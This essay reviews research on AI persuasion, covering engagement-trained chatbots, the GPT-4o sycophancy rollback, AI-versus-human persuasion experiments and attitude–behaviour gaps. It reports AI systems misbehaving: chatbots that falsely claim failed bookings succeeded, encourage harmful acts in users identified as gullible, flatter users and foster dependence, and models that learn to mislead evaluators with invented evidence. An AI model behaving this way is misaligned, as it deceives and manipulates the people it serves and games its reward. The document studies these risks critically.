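Recommender systems are good evidence that training on people's measured responses can make a system better at influencing them, even when nobody can specify how to do it. X claims to have removed every hand-written feature from its ranking, so that a neural network learns from past engagement what each person will respond to. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that any political bias therefore now lies in the trained model, where reading the code won't reveal it.

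That also makes it hard to tell why the algorithm moved people to the right in 2023. In that experiment, conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3% more likely. Leibniz-HBI says earlier versions of the code openly favoured posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm was already promoting right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Musk bought the company. The bias may have come from what users engaged with, the owner's decisions or both.

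Feeds are a limited precedent for trained persuasion. A recommender can only choose among posts that people have already written, whereas a language model can write an argument for a particular conversation. Feeds also affect use more consistently than they affect beliefs. In the Meta experiment, use fell and attitudes stayed the same, while on X both changed for people who switched the algorithm on. And training on engagement favours one side of an argument only if that side attracts more engagement.

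A platform could remove this last limit by adding an opinion to the score. Piccardi and colleagues did something similar when they moved posts according to eight warning signs from earlier research, and 74% of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X. The researchers also put short surveys in the feed, and each participant answered roughly 13 questions about their feelings towards the other party. The researchers used the answers only to measure the effect of their reranking. A platform that collected such answers from millions of users could train its ranking on them, much as it now trains on likes.

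## Chatbots trained on user approval and retention

Chatbot companies collect many of the same signals as social media platforms, such as how long people talk, whether they come back and, if the app has rating buttons, which replies they liked. Training a chatbot on these signals could affect users more than training a feed on them does, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

### Replies chosen to keep people talking

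Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on its users' behaviour. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model further trained on novels, and was very weak by today's standards.

The researchers had 50 million partial conversations and needed to label each reply a success or a failure. Under one rule, a reply succeeded if the user sent at least two more messages, so the last two replies in every conversation counted as failures. Under another, a reply failed if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

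At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues later used this best-of-$k$ method for political persuasion. Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with the plain chatbot in a 30-day test on separate groups of new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
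|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users had still been active with the plain chatbot, about 13% would have been active with the best reward model. The model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so a company that used conversation length as a proxy for retention would have picked the worst of the three models.

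Star ratings were less useful for training than users' behaviour. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, well within the margin of error. In a separate test, a reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether people kept talking lengthened conversations by 51%.

The paper is a rough preprint, written partly by Chai staff, and a few of its numbers are still marked "X". But the tests were large and users were randomly assigned, so the reward models probably caused the gains. Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' opinions or well-being, so a person who enjoyed the app and one who felt unable to leave it would both have counted as successes.

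### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophantic new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

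OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As in a feed, a small change in the weights can be enough to rank a flattering reply above a frank one.

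In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy went away. OpenAI knows its own training best and its explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from users' approval.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies and their patterns of use. This test was unlikely to catch the problem, because a model that wins approval by flattery will also do well in a test of approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly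 off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and would let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs data.

### Finding the users who can be gamed

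In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on users' approval might do. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training, had it talk to simulated users and collected a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for its replies. They then retrained the model on those ratings and repeated the cycle.

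In the first runs, harmful replies could win the approval of every simulated user, and the chatbot became harmful within a few rounds. When its booking tool failed, it told users their tickets were booked. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead. It also encouraged people who already wanted to use drugs or commit violence, and agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

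The researchers then made most users in the therapy-like conversations reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users could be manipulated, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It told them apart using the background information in each conversation, which described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

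Training on user approval can reward harmful replies even if only a small minority of users approve of them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful replies and the other 980 only of sensible ones. A chatbot that gives everyone sensible replies gets 980 approvals, and one that gives everyone harmful replies gets 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the replies it approves of gets all 1,000. Average approval rises only from 98% to 100%, so a company tracking the average might not notice anything unusual.

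Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the chatbot stopped claiming false success and learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. The standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not distinguish the original model from the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were gameable.

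Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful. But other language models played the users, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the setting in which users were considering a harmful act was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to identify gameable users if they exist and can be recognised, but not how many real people are gameable. OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o targeted particular users, but it did say that the model's memory of a user sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse. Such a memory could contain the sort of background information that the chatbot relied on in the experiment.

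### Convincing people without being right

Developers also use reward models trained on the ratings of paid evaluators, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at appearing correct. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

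| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence.

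Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious flaws in the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not receive the story. When they fixed these problems in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they put the flaws back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

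Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users, and the three critics accept that training on users' feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. They object that Wen and colleagues did not show this happening in ordinary RLHF. The objection is convincing, at least for the story questions, because a competent developer would let the model read the text it has to answer questions about.

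The same flaw makes the experiment more interesting as a test of persuasion, because a reward model without access to the story cannot check an answer and can reward little except how convincing the answer sounds. After training on that score, the system's wrong answers fooled more people, even though those people had the story in front of them. The result supports premise 3, that a system can be trained to persuade using measurements of people's responses, although participants had only three minutes to check a claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

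### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophancy affects people who ask for personal advice. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, choosing cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

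In one of three experiments in a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict they had had with someone with a version of GPT-4o for eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. On scales from 1 to 7, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated the model's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

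No group in this experiment talked to a neutral model, so the difference could have come from the agreeable version making people surer of themselves, the critical version making them less sure, or both. People may also prefer flattery less strongly when the alternative is balanced advice than when it is being told they behaved badly. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

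In two further experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Replies that agreed with them had similar effects, which hardly changed when the tone was warmer or when the researchers said the reply came from a human instead of an AI.

### What companies gain from approval

Cheng, Lee and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it encourages them to come back. In the preprint, they add that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. They infer both points from what participants said after a single exchange or conversation, since they had no access to companies' training data or accounts.

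Chai openly optimised for retention, and Irvine and colleagues describe retention as the measure that commercial operators often aim to improve. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and looked at patterns of use before a release, but it did not say in either statement that it rewarded the model for time spent. It also withdrew the April update within days, although test users had liked it, which suggests that a reputation for flattery can also harm a company.

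The incentive also depends on how a company makes money. If users pay a fixed monthly fee, the company earns more when they renew, but every extra message adds to its computing expenses. If it sells advertising, longer conversations let it show more advertisements. Chai's results suggest that a chatbot trained for one of these goals may not be the best for the other.

OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do less about flattery they keep enjoying. If the company judged satisfaction by whether people return, as Chai did with its day-30 measure, it could also reward dependence.

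### Persuasion or only agreement

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o episode describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A chatbot can get approval without agreeing with the user, for example by reporting a failed booking as a success. This is clearly persuasion, because it gives the user a false belief. Agreeing with a user's political opinion, on the other hand, may have no effect on the user. But if a chatbot's agreement makes someone surer of having been right and less inclined to apologize, that is persuasion, even though the person already leaned that way.

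Training a chatbot on thumbs-up data does little to reward arguing people out of their opinions, since many would respond with a thumbs-down. Hackenburg and colleagues' models, by contrast, had to move people towards an assigned side, whatever those people thought beforehand. A political party could use an approval-trained chatbot to make its supporters more certain, but would probably win over few other people with it. These systems are therefore weak evidence for premise 5, that the skill carries over to more dangerous kinds of persuasion.

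Approval might still make later persuasion easier by building trust. In the live conversations, people rated the agreeable model 8% higher for competence and reliability and 9% higher for moral integrity than other people rated the critical model. The researchers did not then have either model argue for an opinion of its own, so they did not test whether people would more readily believe the one that had agreed with them.

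## How persuasive current AI systems are, and why

General-purpose AI models can persuade people without special training. Models released from 2024 to 2026 were more persuasive than champion debaters when given only a written instruction to change someone's mind. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the four preregistered experiments behind this result, which Clark reported in June. The experiments took place in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026, three on political opinions and one on donations.

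### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chat with GPT-4o about something other than politics. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards, they rated the proposal again.

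The human persuaders were ordinary survey participants, talented amateurs, competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers found the amateurs by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and inviting roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and did an average of eight hours' paid research. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. Every group except the ordinary participants competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

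| Persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average and beat the humans on all ten policies. Their lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 points among those already in favour, perhaps because the second group had less room to move.

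These averages could hide an individual who beat the AI. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to judge one person reliably, so the researchers adjusted individual scores towards the group's average. After this adjustment, the best human moved people by 9.9 points, 4.0 points less than the AI's average in the first two experiments.

The format favoured the AI in some ways. Canvassers couldn't use their voice or presence, and human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that a friend or a family doctor might do better.

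### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance. In this experiment they trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first.

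The coaching also gave the debaters their first information about how persuasive they had been, so they were learning from measured outcomes, but with very little data. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, a debater's average over 20 conversations has a standard error of more than 3 points. A debater can learn almost nothing from a single result about which argument worked. A reward model can draw on tens of thousands of conversations, so the debaters' failure to improve much does not show that feedback on measured outcomes is useless.

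The researchers then slowed the AI down and shortened its replies. In the first experiment, the debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The constrained AI had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and aim for about 51 words. The models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted it every day. For example, if replies had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, the researchers would have set a limit of 41 for the rest.

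The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one and no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI's lead over the best humans therefore depended on how much it wrote, how quickly, or both. But volume and speed are unlikely to be the AI's only strengths, because even at human speed it matched champions who had done about 16 hours of paid preparation, and its effect was about twice that of the random laypeople.

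### The number of claims in a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI is more persuasive because it fits more factual claims into a conversation. Using software to count checkable claims, they found about 37 per conversation from the unconstrained AI and about 12 from the constrained AI. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

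The researchers also compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of the AI. They put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions ($R^2=0.89$), though the fit was weaker when they counted only accurate claims. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

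They offer three possible reasons why more claims might help. Each claim could add a little to the effect, a longer list could be more likely to contain the argument that suits a particular listener, or people could treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the second reason is right, a system that can make 37 claims has less need to know about its listener, which would fit the small gains that other experiments found from using personal information.

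The correlation does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. There were only thirteen conditions, and those with more claims also differed in other ways, including the length of the messages and who or what wrote them. An $R^2$ calculated from averages can also be high even if the number of claims barely predicts which individuals change their minds, because averaging removes most of the variation between people. Participants could stop after two turns, so the more receptive ones may have heard more claims because they stayed longer. Slowing the AI was randomized, but it changed length, delay and the number of claims at once.

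One comparison fits the explanation poorly. The researchers report that 54% more claims meant 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that the coached debaters made about five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. At that rate, the constrained AI should have led by about 2 points, which is outside the confidence interval. The debaters may have chosen better claims or made better use of them. A more direct test would randomly assign an AI to make 10 or 30 claims in messages of the same length, sent at the same speed.

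### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment, on donations out of a £1 bonus, is the one Clark described. The researchers designed it to suit the canvassers, whose firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. A control group talked to an AI about an unrelated subject.

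People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group (about 7 pence), and people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more (about 21 pence). The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1), larger than the 10.8 points that Clark reported from an earlier version of the paper. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

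The AI's effect was about three times the canvassers', but that ratio is much less certain than the finding that the AI was more persuasive. The control group had only 341 people, and the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the researchers overstate this result, because people were giving away fractions of a pound and might respond differently to a larger request. AppcoUK's earlier donors had given an average of about £36 each, presumably from their own money rather than money a researcher had just given them. The experiment is good evidence that AI can influence a small, real decision better than these canvassers could in text, but weaker evidence about the work they are normally paid for. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable when the researchers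 offered participants a new bonus months later.

Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Still, the ratings give no sign that the AI persuaded people with facts but seemed cold.

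### How far other studies agree

Earlier research mostly found AI and humans about equally persuasive. Linch cites a review of seven studies that found no significant difference between them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found no significant differences between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, but it had only three to five results for each, so it could easily have missed a difference.

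*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ordinary people could persuade quiz takers to choose a particular answer. The researchers decided at random whether that answer was right or wrong. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude promoted it and 59.9% of the time when a person did, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6).

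Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when promoting wrong answers (10.3 points) than right ones (3.5 points). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so a persuader promoting the right answer had less room to change their answers. When the persuader promoted the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over humans, though it was better than they were at promoting wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment. Both models became less persuasive during the ten-question quiz. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about a point per question, mostly when promoting wrong answers. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time,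 compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose trust in this way. An AI arguing about policy may keep its influence for longer, since people have fewer chances to see that it is wrong.

Liu and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the advantage, which is that Claude expressed more certainty. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and these predicted its success better than the length of its messages did. But in the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Certainty may matter more in a quiz, where each question has a right answer, than in a political discussion. Neither explanation comes from an experiment that varied only the suspected cause. The two papers also share two authors, Luke Hewitt and Ben Tappin, so they are not fully independent.

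A group at Yale ran a more independent test. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, AI changed opinions by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video tested in an earlier study. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the AI typically wrote over 600 words in reply to what people said. The results show that a conversation with AI can be more persuasive than an advertisement, but not that AI is more persuasive than a person given the same opportunity.

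Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that instructing models to concentrate on information made them more persuasive, which is one of the main findings behind the claim-count explanation. Chen and colleagues at Yale did not replicate it. They used the same instructions in their first experiment and similar ones in their second, and found no overall benefit in either. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's models less persuasive. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points when it was told simply to persuade and 11.0 when it was told to concentrate on information.

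Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers were also no more persuasive. The measure was a 1-to-5 rating of how prominent the evidence was, so it could miss the effect of making many claims. The strongest predictor of persuasion was urging people to act, for example by signing a petition. But an AI may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating these associations as causal.

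Linch thinks that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate covers much more than conversation, including negotiation, building relationships and inventing ideologies, and it is based more on AI's apparently limited influence in the world than on laboratory results. That caution is reasonable for persuasion in general, but limited influence is weak evidence against the ability measured in conversations. Few people may have used AI to persuade others, or it may have had little access to the people they want to persuade.

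### General training or training on outcomes

None of these researchers trained the models to persuade. The models' success is evidence that persuasive ability can come from general training, which gives them broad knowledge, fluency and speed. A developer could therefore build a persuasive system without measuring persuasion, as Mowshowitz expected. An average shift of 13 points is still far from the superpersuasion that the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

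These results concern general training rather than optimisation on measured outcomes, so they do not support premise 3, that measurements of people's responses can train a system. They do suggest that a model could also become more persuasive through training on tasks that are easier to check, such as recalling facts, even if no one can verify persuasion itself.

The two routes overlap in practice, because choosing an instruction by its measured effect is a simple form of optimisation on outcomes, even though it leaves the model unchanged. The 2026 political experiments used an information-based strategy that had been the most persuasive of the eight tested in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. In that study, it added 2.26 points to the effect of a plain instruction, almost as much as the reward model added for the open Llama models.

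The companies' own training may also have contributed. OpenAI has confirmed using approval ratings as a reward, and users may approve of the same thorough, pleasant replies that make a model persuasive. Chen and colleagues attribute the recent gains in persuasion to general capability, but Claude was consistently the most persuasive in their experiments and Grok usually the least. GPT-4o also did about as well as the much newer GPT-5.4 in the expert comparison, though general capability alone should have given the newer model a clearer lead. The differences could come from post-training, but companies do not publish their full training data.

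Developers could investigate why a model is persuasive by testing it on people after each stage of its training. A jump in persuasiveness after training on mathematics and code would suggest that general ability is responsible, while a jump after training on users' ratings would suggest that learning to win approval is. Dalmiere and colleagues made this comparison with a small model, but their groups were too small to detect modest differences.

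A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same conversations, for the same amount of training. One copy would be rewarded according to the real changes in opinion, and the other according to the same numbers shuffled at random. Only the first could learn what had worked, so if it then persuaded new people better than the second, the difference would have come from the measured outcomes.

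The researchers would also need to compare the copies at equal length and speed. The Decoder reports that the reward model in the 2025 study made replies more informative as well as more persuasive. If the advantage disappeared at equal length, training on outcomes might only have taught the model to say more, which a developer could simply instruct it to do. If some of the advantage remained, the model would have learned something about which arguments work.

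Researchers outside the big companies could run this test on an open model, but they would need many conversations with measured results. The 2026 experiments produced 18,978 conversations, including the controls, but Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not allow them to share the rest because the transcripts often contain personal data and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train a persuasive model.

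## Attitude change as a stand-in for behaviour

Most of the political experiments so far asked people for their opinion at the end of a conversation. But campaigns and charities usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. According to premise 4, what developers can measure is close enough to the beliefs and behaviour that matter. One test of this is whether the messages that change opinions most are also the ones that get people to act.

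### What happens when intentions change

An attitude is an overall evaluation of something, such as a policy or an activity, and an intention is a decision to act. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports that the average correlation with later behaviour is 0.30 for attitudes and 0.42 for intentions. These figures fall to 0.14 and 0.22 after adjusting for past behaviour.

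Correlations like these don't show how much changing people's attitudes or intentions will change their behaviour, as Sheeran and Webb note in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*. Keen runners like running and do it, but an advertisement that makes other people like the idea of running may not get them to run.

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by $d=0.66$ and behaviour by only $d=0.36$. A similar review of attitudes, which Conner and Norman summarise, found changes of $d=0.47$ in attitudes and $d=0.38$ in behaviour. Both reviews included only experiments that had succeeded in changing the intention or attitude. This selection probably exaggerates the change in intention or attitude, just as picking the winner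 of a megastudy exaggerates the winner's effect, so the real gap between the change in intention and the change in behaviour may be smaller.

A constant loss between attitude and behaviour would do little harm in training because it would keep the messages in the same order, as would a simulated listener that doubled every effect. It is fairly reassuring that the experiments in Webb and Sheeran that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. But the experiments covered many kinds of behaviour and treatment, including financial incentives, so they are weak evidence about choosing between two messages for the same cause.

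O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared the effects of message versions on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, using 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. One version's advantage over another was very similar on all three outcomes, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. However, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies and found that such variations make little difference on average. If most variations have almost no average effect on any outcome, the outcomes will appear to agree even if attitudes are a poor guide to which particular message gets people to act.

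### Conversations about real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour after the same conversations. Its two experiments, run in Britain in September 2025 and March 2026, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

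The researchers randomly assigned each participant a petition and a conversation with an AI model. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Most participants talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign, while a control group discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it before and after the conversation. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation, and the researchers counted them as signing only if they completed every step.

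| Behaviour | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Share of own bonus donated to the organisation | +4.9 pp | not measured |
| Directed charity money to the organisation rather than an alternative | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |

In September, participants could also raise 3 pence for the organisation with each click of a button, up to 100 clicks. The persuasive conversations added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded the petition on child poverty.

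The effects on petition signing are as large as many that other studies have found for face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although those studies differ a great deal. The signing results show that AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. But the participants were being paid to stay in the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort.

### Support and signatures

The conversations that raised support most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In September, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of instruction. The correlation between the combinations' effects on support and on signing was 0.05. In March, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

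One of the strategies was to present facts about the issue, which had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study of political opinions. In September, presenting facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a list of 200, but it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the random instructions. In March, it was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

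How much people said they had learned showed the same split. Across conditions, it correlated at more than 0.8 with the effect on support in both experiments, but slightly negatively with the effect on signing.

In experiments at Google DeepMind, changes in belief also did not always come with changes in behaviour. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either talked to the model or read cards that also argued for one side. In the public policy experiments, the model changed more people's beliefs than the cards did and made more of them willing to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. In the investment experiments, it changed beliefs and the number of people who staked part of a bonus, but not requests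 for professional advice. In the health supplement experiments, it changed some beliefs but neither of the two behaviours measured.

The petitions and charities in these experiments were fictitious, though participants didn't know that. Researchers compared the model with cards of one-sided reading material, so a null result shows only that the model did no better than the cards. Still, the results suggest that the link between belief and behaviour depends on the subject and on which action researchers measure.

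### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain their result with a distinction from political science between persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing someone's mind, and mobilisation, getting people to act on a view they already hold. The conversations raised support mainly among people who had not been strong supporters of the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who had.

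This makes sense if facts help a doubter decide but give a supporter little new information. A supporter may need only a request or help with planning. The researchers also checked whether supporters had too little room to raise their ratings on a 7-point scale, and report that this does not explain the pattern. The idea that facts help doubters more is plausible, but it still needs a direct test because the pattern came from exploratory analyses.

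The table shows how mobilisation can reverse the ranking of two messages. It uses invented figures for two groups of 1,000 people, each with 500 doubters and 500 supporters.

| Message | Average rise in support (0–100 scale) | Extra signatures from doubters | Extra signatures from supporters | Total extra signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the issue | 6 points | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Help with planning to sign | 1 point | 10 | 190 | 200 |

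An opinion survey would favour the facts, although the other message produces twice as many signatures.

### Whether the experiments could have missed a correlation

The September experiment had fifteen conditions and the March experiment had eight, which are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for September and −0.60 to 0.79 for March. Both experiments are therefore compatible with a moderate positive correlation, and the March interval includes the 0.57 that Webb and Sheeran found.

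Noise could also hide a correlation. In September, each combination of model and instruction had only about 430 people. If around half of them signed, a comparison of two groups that size could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more. Much of the variation in signing between conditions may therefore have been chance, which would push the measured correlation towards zero.

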